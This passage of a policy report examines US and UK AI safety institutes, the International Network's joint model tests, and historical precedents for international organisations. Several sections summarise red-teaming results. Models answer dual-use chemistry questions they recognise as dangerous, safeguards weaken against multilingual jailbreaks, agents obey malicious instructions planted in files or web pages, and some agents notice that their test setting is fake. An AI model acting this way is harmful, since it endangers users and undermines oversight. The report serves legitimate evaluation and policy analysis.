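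The nearest thing to new results came from a company, Scale AI. In October it released DualChem, a set of 600 questions it had developed with the centre, whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They got around half right, and the best got about two-thirds. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. The partnership began in February 2025, four months before the first renaming, and the work continued through two changes of name.

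### The bill to put the centre into law

A statute would make the centre harder to weaken. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that on 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year. That would double its budget, to about a quarter of the British institute's.

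Some of the provisions address the centre's current problems fairly directly. The commerce secretary would have three months to appoint a director. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Had those last two provisions been in force, it would have been harder to give the centre only a marginal role in Executive Order 14409.

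The bill would not make the centre a regulator, though. Companies would still volunteer their models, the director could choose whether to publish an assessment, and no government in the United States could use what a company had shared to regulate that company. The centre would also expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. On the six tests of institutional thickness, it would gain written rules and a more secure budget at home, but no powers that an international agency could later use.

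In November the centre still had its old budget and no permanent director. Even if a bill passed, it would only authorise the larger sum, and Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money.

### Retreat, narrowing or protection

Some people who follow the institutes see the renamings as a retreat from safety, others as a narrowing to national security, and others as a way to protect the same work under a name that politicians dislike less.

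Carvao (2025) argues that the US institute's change of name marked a retreat from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's language, the instruction to resist foreign regulation, the flat budget, the vacant director's post and the missing test reports all fit that account. But the government also forced one company to withdraw its best models and asked another to hold back a launch, which it would not have done if it had stopped worrying about dangerous AI. Carvao's point about accountability has held up better than the one about risk, because the government seems more worried about advanced AI than it was in June 2025 and less willing to explain in public what it has found.

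The evidence for a narrowing is stronger and comes from both countries. AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, saw the British partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The American mandate, the choice of chemistry for DualChem and the hacking benchmark also suggest a turn towards security. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a wider movement in which the question of who may use these models passes from open politics to national security. But the narrowing has limits, since the American centre has also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI before officials buy it, and its work on the statistics of testing would be as useful for a tutoring program as for a weapons test.

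In June 2025, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The facts supported this view for about a year. The US office stayed inside NIST, kept its two agreements and added three more, and continued to take part in the Network. Hogarth describes the British institute similarly, and the facts still support that description.

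In the United States, the dull name seems to have stopped protecting the centre in the spring of 2026. When Mythos showed that a model's hacking ability was a matter for the president, offices with more power took over the decisions. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that a dull name helps only while few powerful people care about the office.

On balance, the British institute looks like the same organisation with a narrower remit. The American centre's remit has also narrowed, and it has lost much of its independence and visibility. Both countries still do testing, so both have something to contribute to an agency, but Britain's contribution is safer to count on.

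### Stronger at home, warier abroad

Working with defence and intelligence agencies can make an institute better at its job. Those agencies know how attackers operate and can tell testers which model abilities would help an attacker. Their involvement also gives finance ministers a reason to keep funding the institute. Companies may also be more willing to give an unreleased model to an institute that knows how to keep secrets.

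The same secrecy makes it hard to cooperate with other countries. In the Network's first joint exercise, the institutes could find the cause of a disagreement by comparing code. If British testers disagreed with the NSA about a model's hacking abilities, they could not do the same unless the NSA let them see its classified benchmark. The executive order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention foreign institutes.

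The other difficulty is access to the models. Just Security reports that the June directive stopped all foreign governments, including close allies already using Mythos to look for security flaws, from using Anthropic's advanced models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) found that some governments had begun to doubt whether they could depend on the United States. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described this unpredictability as a barrier to sharing information about risks. It is also unclear whether allies will be among the "trusted partners" who receive covered models early. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

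This could affect the British institute more than any change to its own mandate. Most of the leading developers are American, and the institute has no legal power to demand their models. If the US government told those companies not to share an unreleased model with foreign governments, Britain's larger budget and steadier staff would help little.

There is also evidence of continued cooperation. Kyle told Parliament that Britain would share the institute's research with its allies. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 weeks after the export controls, so the controls did not end their cooperation. The House bill would expressly allow the American centre to exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that American law treats as adversaries, including China.

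All this suggests that security-minded institutes will share information freely about other countries' models and cautiously about their own. This policy is sensible for an alliance and produces useful work on Chinese systems, but a central agency would need each government to be open about its own country's models.

### What would settle the matter

The American centre could answer much of the criticism by publishing a full test of a leading American model, as it has done for Chinese ones. If it reported serious faults in a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the White House did not change the report, that would be hard to reconcile with claims that the centre has retreated from safety or is under political control. If it continues to issue only guidance while Congress asks for results, the critics will have the stronger case.

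Publishing the August framework would also help, because it would show whether the centre's testers work on covered models during the 30 days or only learn about them afterwards. The fate of the House bill is a limited test because, although a permanent director and $20 million would show that Congress wants the centre to last, the director could still keep every assessment private.

The most useful evidence about the British institute would be a yearly count of its staff working on crime, on weapons and hacking, and on models that escape human control. If the last group held steady or grew, Kyle's assurance that the work would not change would look justified. If it shrank while the criminal misuse team expanded, the institute's focus would have narrowed more than the government admits.

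The next test of whether the two offices will share what they know will come when the NSA designates another American model as covered. If British testers can examine the model before release and compare their results with the Americans', the turn to security will still allow the kind of cooperation that an agency needs. If they have to wait until its public release, even the closest allies will be excluded from pre-release testing.

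## What the Network does together and who runs it

Britain and the United States are only two of the Network's ten members. By July 2025 the members had published three joint tests of AI models. Since then they have renamed the Network, made Britain its coordinator and written their first guidance for testers. A future agency could use much of this work, but a few members did most of it, and none of the published tests seems to have involved an unreleased model.

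### Joint tests of chatbots and agents

For the Network's launch in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics and reading, and their scores differed. The Americans also tested it in fourteen languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

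Their next joint test, published as the Paris summit opened in February 2025, relied heavily on native speakers. Nine members took part, all except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of them meant to get the models to help with crime, invade someone's privacy or copy protected work. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

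Marking the answers was difficult. Singapore had another AI model judge them, and people at the member institutes then checked its marks. They disagreed with it on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning. Canada's markers found that one prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" as a breach of copyright, although the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Better marking could not solve that problem, and an international agency would have the same trouble with any test that depends on national law.

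The same nine members then tested AI agents and published the results in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. These rates were much lower than in the chatbot test, although the models and tasks were different.

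A high score could also mislead. Canada's markers found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. They suspected this was because the agents were less able to carry out instructions in Farsi, and expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Britain led the hacking part of the exercise, in which its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on two sets of hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the limit on how much text an agent could read and write produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the tests mattered more. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The United States did not take part, but the testers used the American centre's version of the harder puzzles.

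Six institutes divided the analysis of the hacking tests among themselves, and their report contradicts itself on one point. In the detailed analysis, Model E performed worse when testers made its answers more random, while Model F hardly changed. In the list of key findings, the two models are swapped. A permanent editor would probably have caught this small error.

Korea and Singapore then tested agents together, without the other members. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes eleven scenarios, such as processing a refund or setting up a new employee's accounts. Both institutes tested the same three models, running every scenario ten times on each. The best model completed the task correctly and without leaking anything in 39% of Singapore's runs but 8% of Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences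 in their set-ups and in the software that connected the models to their tools.

The models finished in the same order in both countries, and human checkers disagreed with the AI judge on safety at the same rate, 18%. But the 31-point gap was about three times the largest gap in the 2024 reading test, even though the two institutes had agreed on the scenarios beforehand. An agent's score depends on its tools and surroundings as well as the model, so common methods may become harder to achieve as governments test more agents.

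### The meeting in San Diego

The Network took its present name in San Diego in December 2025, when its members met alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator and help shape the members' work on measurement, but it gave no budget or length of term.

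In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the members agreed. For example, testers should state the purpose of a test, report how uncertain the result is and give others enough detail to repeat it. The post also listed five open questions, including whether a test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause real-world harm. That question is a better sign of the Network's direction than the word missing from its name, because an agency concerned with dangerous AI would need such a theory to decide which tests to run.

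The United States no longer chairs the Network but still has a good deal of influence. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the points agreed in San Diego reflected many of its own centre's efforts. It wanted the Network's practices to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The members' later guidance repeatedly refers testers to a NIST draft for further detail.

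### What the first guidance asks testers to do

The members finished that guidance in time for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. They wrote it mainly for outside testers who assess AI for businesses and governments and will often use tests that others have published.

Suppose a small firm wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises it to first write down why it wants to know and exactly which ability it means to measure. The firm should then look for a published test of that ability and inspect some of the questions. It should avoid a test on which all the leading models already score near the top, and consider whether the model might have seen the questions in training.

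Next, the firm should divide the questions into three groups. With 200 questions, it might use four to try things out by hand, 146 to find the instructions that work best, and the last 50 only for the final score. Using those 50 earlier would be like letting a student practise on the exam paper, and the members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work.

The firm should start with a small trial and run each question more than once. It should keep complete records, including the model's version and the company that hosted it, because two hosts can run the same model differently. If an AI model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks. Someone should also read failed attempts and other odd results, which may show that a question was faulty, that the model looked up the answers online or that it detected it was being tested. The same check could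 have caught the wrongly named file in the hacking puzzles.

This is good advice, and much of it deals with problems the institutes had met themselves. But nobody has to follow it, and it mostly leaves out agent testing, where Korea and Singapore differed so widely. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will give agents particular attention.

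### Ten offices with different jobs

The members do very different jobs at home. Singapore's institute runs large tests and builds software for them. France and Korea have mostly supplied languages and markers, but each also ran its own version of the agent test. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud.

Canada's institute is mainly a coordinating office. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a small team in that ministry handles policy and international work, while a research charity and the National Research Council manage the research. The institute began with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. According to the ministry's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, the government has since announced another 50 million to expand it.

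The EU's AI Office is the most unusual member because it enforces a law. Companies must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, test a company's model and order it to reduce a risk. It can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030.

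These differences help the members divide the work, since a country without a large testing team can still translate prompts or write tasks. They also make it harder to agree on what the Network is for. The American centre is instructed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, but the Network also includes an office that can fine American companies. The two can agree on how to calculate a margin of error, but they would find it much harder to agree that a particular score should delay a model's release.

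### Coordinator or secretariat

As coordinator, Britain does some of the work of a small secretariat. Its officials took on the job of turning the San Diego discussions into guidance, which the members finished about seven months later. That was quick for ten governments, and it suggests that the Network can produce a document without a headquarters.

But these officials, like most of the scientific report's staff, answer only to the British government. They might hesitate to remind Britain of a promise it had not kept, and if the British and French institutes disagreed over a test result, the coordinator would be one of the parties. UK AISI has referred to its role as coordinator "in 2026", which may mean that the role lasts one year. A secretariat's staff would work for all ten members, could remind Britain of its promises, and would stay on when the leadership changed.

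A secretariat would also keep a single set of records. Members now put the Network's papers on their own websites, and the accounts do not always match. Vij and colleagues credit Singapore with leading the language test, while the Canadian ministry credits Singapore and Britain. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) adds Japan. This discrepancy matters little, but conflicting accounts of what members had agreed about a dangerous model would matter much more.

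### What the members can tell each other

The Network's mission statement promises that members will share results "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tries to work out what that should mean for the two institutes with the best access to leading developers. Before sharing something that would be useful to the others, an institute should ask whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak would help a rival or an attacker. The answers lead to three kinds of treatment:

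| What to do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards and software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods; early research; forecasts; test results once a model is public |
| Keep from the Network, but perhaps tell a trusted ally | Results or access before release; model weights; detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

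Suppose a model completes 62 of 100 hacking tasks set by the British institute. Allowing for chance, its success rate on similar tasks would probably be between 52% and 71%. The model and the tasks would determine what Britain could tell the other nine members.

If the tasks came from a public test and anyone could already download the model, Britain could share everything, including its code and a record of each attempt. The French institute could repeat the test and look for mistakes.

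Now suppose that a company is already selling the model but keeps its weights private, and that the British wrote the tasks. Britain could share the score, the range and a description of how it made the tasks. It would probably hold back the tasks themselves, because they might help criminals or end up in the training data of later models. The French would then have to take the result partly on trust. If they wrote their own tasks and got 45%, neither side could easily tell whether the difference came from the model or the tasks.

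If the company had not yet released the model, Britain would probably tell the Network nothing, because even the score alone could reveal to competitors how far the company had got. Britain might tell the Americans, but the other eight members would learn of the danger only when the public did, or later.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests that testers could send successful jailbreak methods securely to the Network's members as well as to the developer, whereas Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share such detailed methods. The Canadian approach would let more governments check a worrying result. But a company that voluntarily lets the British institute test its model might object if the findings then went to the EU's AI Office, which could use them to start an investigation. The AI Office also has to protect the trade secrets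 that companies give it under EU law, so it cannot simply pass on what it learns.

### How thick the Network is

The Network does better than the summits on the six tests of institutional thickness, but mainly because of its membership and agenda. It has kept the same ten members since its launch, through a change of government in Washington and two years in which several members changed their names or priorities. But it has no public procedure for admitting others. India is not a member, although it hosted a summit at which the Network was due to meet.

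The agenda has also carried over from one meeting to the next, which rarely happens at the summits. After markers said that seeing the AI judge's verdicts might influence them, Singapore kept those verdicts separate in the agent test. It also used two AI judges instead of one. Korea and Singapore then designed more realistic tasks because agents in the earlier test had sometimes noticed that their surroundings were fake. The Network is building up knowledge as a technical body does, though so far mostly about method.

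The Network has few written rules. The Canadian ministry says that members made decisions about governance in Vancouver in July 2025, but there is still no public charter setting out how they vote or how long a coordinator serves. The Network has no staff or budget of its own. Members pay for their own work and sometimes fund joint projects, such as a C$1 million partnership between Canada and Britain for research on AI alignment.

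The members have given the Network no powers. The AI Office's powers come from EU law and do not depend on the Network.

### Whether shared methods lead to a shared body

Optimists such as Belfield expect common testing methods to create demand for an institution that checks whether everyone uses them properly. The Network has now produced some common methods, so one can ask which of the remaining jobs would need a central staff.

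Many of the Network's joint tasks do not require a central body. Members have translated prompts, compared scores, built software and written guidance without one. A few permanent employees would save time and catch errors, but the work would go on without them. Shared methods can make a central body less necessary, because an institute that trusts another's test has less reason to want a third party to repeat it.

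Settling disputes is a stronger reason for having a central staff. Korea and Singapore, like the institutes in the 2024 reading test, could simply publish their different figures. If a model's release had depended on the result, a temporary panel of three members with no stake in the case could have settled the disagreement. Permanent staff would become worthwhile if there were many disputes, or if companies complained that each panel used different rules.

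A central office could also hold secrets that members will not send to nine other governments. For example, it could run private test questions on a model without showing them to anyone else, and every member would get a result from the same test. But the office would be an attractive target for spies, and governments would have to trust its staff more than they trust each other. If everyone relied on one set of questions, any flaws in it would affect every member's results. Thurnherr warns of a similar danger when institutes avoid all duplication in their research. The Canadian institute suggests instead that Network members and other impartial testers keep private questions themselves, which avoids some of these problems but makes results harder to compare.

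In the near future, demand for a central agency is most likely to come from accreditation, which means checking that a testing firm is competent and honest. The Network's guidance is for outside testers, and their customers will want to know which testers follow it. Someone has to inspect the firms and withdraw accreditation from those that do bad work. But each country could do this itself and recognise the others' certificates, and governments seem to be starting with national schemes. Canada is already developing its own Trusted AI Certification.

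The EU may show the limits of the optimists' argument. If the AI Office orders a company to fix a model because of a test, the company may cite another institute's lower score in its defence. Europe would then have a strong reason to agree on testing methods with the other members. But the company would take its case to the EU's courts, which already have the power to decide it, so the demand for a decision would strengthen a European institution.

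Shared methods therefore seem useful to an agency but unlikely to lead to one while the Network's results have no consequences. If governments attached consequences to those results, they would need the panel, the guarded questions and the accredited testers fairly soon, though they might build them outside the Network.

### Tests for 2027

The Korean and Singaporean scenarios offer a good way to check whether the next guidance works. Once the members agree on how to test agents, the two institutes could rerun the scenarios, each with its own staff and computers. If their scores for the best model came within a few points of each other, an agency could start with a method that works in more than one country. If the scores were still 30 points apart, the guidance would have made little difference.

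If another member took over as coordinator and the work on agents continued without a long break, the Network would depend less on British goodwill. Jointly paying for even two or three permanent staff would be a bigger step, because they could stay when the coordinator changed.

Neither change would give the Network any authority. To give it some, members would have to agree in advance to accept somebody else's decision in a dispute over a test. They could try this first on an open-weight model, which has few secrets to protect. It would be harder with a model from a member's own leading company if the release date were already set and a panel of foreign testers recommended delay.

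## When conferences and loose networks have become organisations

The AI summits move from country to country without a permanent office, and the Network is a loose group of technical officials. Two earlier arrangements of this kind grew into organisations. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) opened its first offices after 1990 and became the OSCE in 1995, and the Financial Stability Forum became the Financial Stability Board in 2009. By contrast, the Global Partnership on AI joined the OECD in 2024, the Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016 and passed their tasks to other bodies, and the G20 has met since 1999 without a permanent secretariat.

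Five facts about each case help explain what happened: whether the body already had staff, who sponsored the change, what triggered it, whether the main powers already belonged, and how many years it took.

### The CSCE's fifteen years without an address

The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all the European states negotiated the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of political promises on borders, military activity, trade and human rights, at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). According to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Beyond the CSCE's Institutional Development* (1992), some early proposals had included a treaty, a headquarters and a secretariat, but governments adopted none of these. For the next fifteen years the CSCE moved from one conference to another "with no fixed address or schedule".

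The hosts supplied the staff, much as the hosts of the AI summits do. At the original negotiations in Helsinki and Geneva, a citizen of the host country served as Executive Secretary and handled the technical arrangements, according to CVCE, an online archive of European history.

The end of the Cold War changed what governments wanted from the CSCE. Many of them now hoped it could become the main security system for the whole continent, and in November 1990 their leaders met in Paris and gave it three small offices. The Charter of Paris and its supplementary document, which the OSCE publishes, set out the staff of each:

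- a secretariat in Prague, with a director and three officers, to support meetings and keep the archive;
- a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna, with a director and two officers, to help states exchange military information;
- an Office for Free Elections in Warsaw, with a director and one officer.

The offices had nine senior posts in total, plus some administrative and technical staff. Governments lent staff for the nine posts and kept paying their salaries. All the participating states shared the running costs, and the host countries paid for the buildings. A director could serve only one three-year term, and a country could normally fill only one of the nine posts. These rules kept the offices cheap and made it hard for any one government to control them.

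The leaders also agreed that their foreign ministers would meet at least once a year and that a committee of senior officials would prepare those meetings and carry out the decisions. These arrangements probably mattered as much as the offices, because they gave the new staff regular work and somebody to report to.

The CSCE kept growing in small steps. In December 1992 the ministers created the post of Secretary General in Vienna, according to CVCE. Two years later the leaders changed the name from "Conference" to "Organization", effective 1 January 1995. The CSCE's *Budapest Document* (1994) states that the new name did not change the participants' commitments or the body's legal status. The name followed the change by several years, since the body already had a Secretary General, several offices and missions in the field.

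The participants did all this without a treaty. The Charter of Paris says that it cannot be registered with the UN as one. A conference can therefore acquire a staff, a shared budget and permanent offices through political agreements alone, which is encouraging for anyone who doubts that the US Senate would ratify an AI treaty.

The OSCE also shows that such a body may still lack a secure budget decades later. It decides by consensus, so any one of its 57 states can block the annual budget. *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026) describes how this left the organisation without an approved budget from 2021 until March 2026. It survived on monthly emergency funding, which made long-term planning very difficult. The states approved the 2027 budget on time, as the OSCE (2026) announced on 27 November. But the consensus rule remains, and Kantaria warns that the deadlock could happen again.

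If any member state could block an AI secretariat's budget, as in the OSCE, the secretariat would depend on the continued consent of both Washington and Beijing. Kantaria advises against suspending states that block the budget, because the OSCE would lose its value as a place for rivals to talk. She recommends more flexible procedures and more voluntary contributions that donors do not tie to particular projects. An AI body could adopt such safeguards from the start, before it has a budget for any government to block.

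### A weak forum that a crisis made useful

The Financial Stability Forum resembled the Network more than the summits, because it brought together specialists from national authorities. After the East Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, to propose better ways for regulators to work together. In *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, Tietmeyer (1999) found that banking, insurance and securities regulators each watched their own part of the market, and nobody had enough information to judge the risks to the whole.

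Tietmeyer wrote that "sweeping institutional changes are not needed" and proposed a forum that would initially meet twice a year. The G7's finance ministries, central banks and regulators would attend, along with the IMF, the World Bank and the main groups that set financial standards. A small secretariat would work from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which already provided staff for several committees of central bankers. He suggested the BIS's general manager, Andrew Crockett, as the first chair. The Forum first met in April 1999, two months after the report.

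The Financial Stability Forum achieved little in its first decade, according to *Governing Financial Stability* (Pagliari, 2013). The Forum chose twelve key standards for sound financial systems but left the IMF and the World Bank to check whether countries followed them. Countries could refuse a review or block the publication of its results. The United States urged poorer countries to accept reviews but refused one itself until 2008. Members discussed the strains in the American housing market before the crisis but did little about them.

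The Forum took on a larger role after the crisis of 2007, which exposed failures across several parts of the financial system at once, the problem Tietmeyer had identified. In 2006 the Forum had still looked like a talking shop and seemed likely to remain one. It met in September 2007 and set up a working group of senior central bankers and regulators. By April 2008 the group had produced 67 recommendations, and the Forum was giving other bodies deadlines for carrying them out.

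At their first summit that November, the G20 leaders largely followed the Forum's plan. They also wanted the Forum to admit more countries, because the large emerging economies objected to rules written without them. In London in April 2009, the leaders agreed to expand the Forum and re-establish it as the Financial Stability Board, as the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) records.

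When the Financial Stability Forum became the Financial Stability Board in 2009, it gained a full-time Secretary General, a larger secretariat and firmer obligations for its members. The BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) says that members would have to implement international standards and accept regular peer reviews. By January 2010 every member, including those that had previously refused, had gone through an IMF and World Bank review or was preparing for one.

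The Forum had started with the G7 and added Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. When it became the Board, it also took in the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission. The FSB's *Financial Stability Board Charter* (2009) lists China's finance ministry, central bank and banking regulator as members. China's authorities had therefore been outside the network for ten years and joined when governments strengthened it.

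The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is still a long way from an agency like the IAEA. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and its members decide by consensus. It became a legal entity only in January 2013, when, according to the FSB, it registered as an association under Swiss law. It had about twenty staff in 2012, more than double the Forum's number, and reported up to 40 in September 2026. They still work at the BIS, under contracts with the BIS rather than the FSB.

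The Financial Stability Board has no legal powers, but it can have some effect because its members do. If the Board agrees on a rule for large banks, the Bank of England or the US Federal Reserve can impose it at home. The Board can also embarrass countries that refuse to cooperate. In an early exercise it reviewed 61 jurisdictions and found only two, Venezuela and Libya, in danger of sanctions, mainly because they would not engage with it. Member governments would have had to impose any penalty.

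### How the OECD took over the Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2018 as a body separate from the OECD. The OECD later ran the partnership's secretariat under an agreement with the two governments that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent part of that year negotiating a replacement, according to the paper that set out the partnership's merger with the OECD (GPAI, 2024). The paper went to the partnership's Executive Council in June 2024, and ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

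The new partnership combined the members of both bodies, 44 countries in all (OECD, 2024). Only six of these were outside the OECD, which had 38 members. Other countries could apply if they committed to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles.

An expiring contract was enough to force a decision about the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), without any crisis. The OECD already employed the partnership's staff and knew its work, so a merger was an easy choice. The partnership also remained politically distinct. Its ministers met again in Belgrade in December 2024, and one of the two chairs was Serbia, which is not an OECD member, according to the declaration published by GPAI (2024).

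As one would expect, absorption made the partnership more secure but gave it no power to inspect anyone or give orders. China belonged to neither body before the merger and did not join as part of it.

### What the Nuclear Security Summits left behind

President Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Kile's *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security* reports that 52 countries attended the last summit, 35 of them represented by a head of state or government.

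The nuclear security summits ended in Obama's final year in office. In their communiqué, the leaders at the Nuclear Security Summit (2016) announced the end of the process "in this format" and attached five action plans, in which participation was voluntary. Each plan supported an existing organisation or initiative: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two looser partnerships against nuclear terrorism and the spread of dangerous weapons. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Action Plan* (2016) gave the IAEA the central role in strengthening nuclear security worldwide and described a stronger agency as crucial to continuing the summits' work.

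Some of the countries also created a Nuclear Security Contact Group. Under its founding statement from the Nuclear Security Summit (2016), each participating government would name a senior official. These officials would meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference to assess progress on the promises made at all four summits, including those made by individual countries or small groups. The Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* counted 29 founding countries, while World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series* listed 39 governments, including the United States and China.

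The Contact Group is a useful model for the AI summits because it needs hardly any money or staff. Its officials travel to a meeting that many of their colleagues attend anyway, and the IAEA's permanent staff are in the same building. The group also follows up on promises from earlier summits, and no one has been responsible for doing this in the AI series.

The nuclear security summits are a limited precedent because they did not have to create an agency. The leaders could hand over their work because the IAEA had existed since 1957 and already had members, inspectors and a budget. The summits gave it more political support and more to do.

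### How the G20 manages without a secretariat

The G20 began as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors in 1999, the same year the Financial Stability Forum was founded. Heads of government have met as the G20 since November 2008. The presidency rotates among countries, with a troika of hosts like the one proposed for the AI summits.

The G20 has no permanent office, but it can keep track of its promises, at least when its members care enough. At their London summit in April 2009, the leaders published a progress report on each of the 47 actions they had agreed in Washington less than five months earlier. The AI summits have never done anything similar.

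The G20 can do this partly because other organisations do much of its work. The Financial Stability Board reports to it regularly on whether countries have carried out financial reforms. The IMF has helped look for early signs of financial trouble, and the OECD also provides support. The G20 leaders strengthened the Board's staff and rules but left their own summit as loose as before.

The G20 shows that a summit series can last for decades without becoming an organisation, and that it can create or strengthen one along the way. This is some evidence against the view that the AI summits will need a secretariat to survive. But the G20 has a fixed core of members, several capable institutions to call on, and finance ministries and central banks that can carry out much of what it decides.

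### The five cases compared

| Case | Staff before the change | Sponsor | Trigger | Were the main powers members? | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSCE to OSCE | None until 1990 | Leaders of the participating states | End of the Cold War | Yes, including both superpowers | 15 to first offices, 20 to new name |
| Financial Stability Forum to Board | Fewer than ten, at the BIS | G20 leaders | Financial crisis | The G7 were; China joined at the change | 10 |
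| Global Partnership on AI to OECD | OECD secretariat | Members of both bodies | Expiring agreement | The US was; China was not | 6 |
| Nuclear Security Summits to other bodies | No permanent staff | US president | Planned end of series | Mostly; Russia stayed away in 2016 | 6 |
| G20 | None | Rotating presidency | No change of form | Yes | None after 27 |

The CSCE had no staff when it began to grow, so a body doesn't need an office first. The Forum had a few staff and a host, which probably helped it respond quickly to the financial crisis. In both cases, heads of government backed the change after an event altered their view of the problem, and neither body became an organisation simply because its secretariat did its job well.

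Both changes also came quickly, after long periods in which little happened. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and a year later the CSCE states agreed to create its first offices. The Forum became the Board less than two years after the financial crisis began. The summits' slow progress since 2023 is therefore weak evidence about what governments would do after a serious shock, though it is better evidence that they will not build an agency without one.

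### The bodies that nobody remembers

All five cases are well known, two of them largely because they became organisations. Many other groups of governments have met for a few years and achieved little. Research on larger numbers of international bodies gives some idea of how unusual the successes may be.

*Organization without Delegation* (2013), by Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal (who also co-wrote the Oxford Martin memo), gives a widely used definition of an informal intergovernmental organisation. Such an organisation has an explicitly shared purpose, identifiable member states and regular meetings, but no treaty, independent secretariat or headquarters. The G20 fits this definition closely. The AI summits fit less well because their participants change. The Network consists mostly of government offices, so it is closer to what political scientists call a transgovernmental network,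 in which officials below the level of heads of government and foreign ministers deal directly with one another.

Vabulas and Snidal argue that governments often choose informality because it lets them act quickly, keep control of sensitive information and avoid handing authority to an international staff. Formal organisations are better at binding their members, managing routine work and saving effort over the long run. On this account, an informal body may stay informal because its members prefer it, so a lack of growth is not necessarily a failure.

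*Cooperation under Autonomy* (2021) describes their later dataset, which contains well over a hundred informal organisations. The number has grown quickly in recent decades, while the number of formal organisations has levelled off. If informal bodies usually became formal ones, the formal total would probably keep rising. The figures therefore suggest that it is uncommon for an informal body to become a formal organisation as the CSCE did, though they do not show how likely any particular body is to do so.

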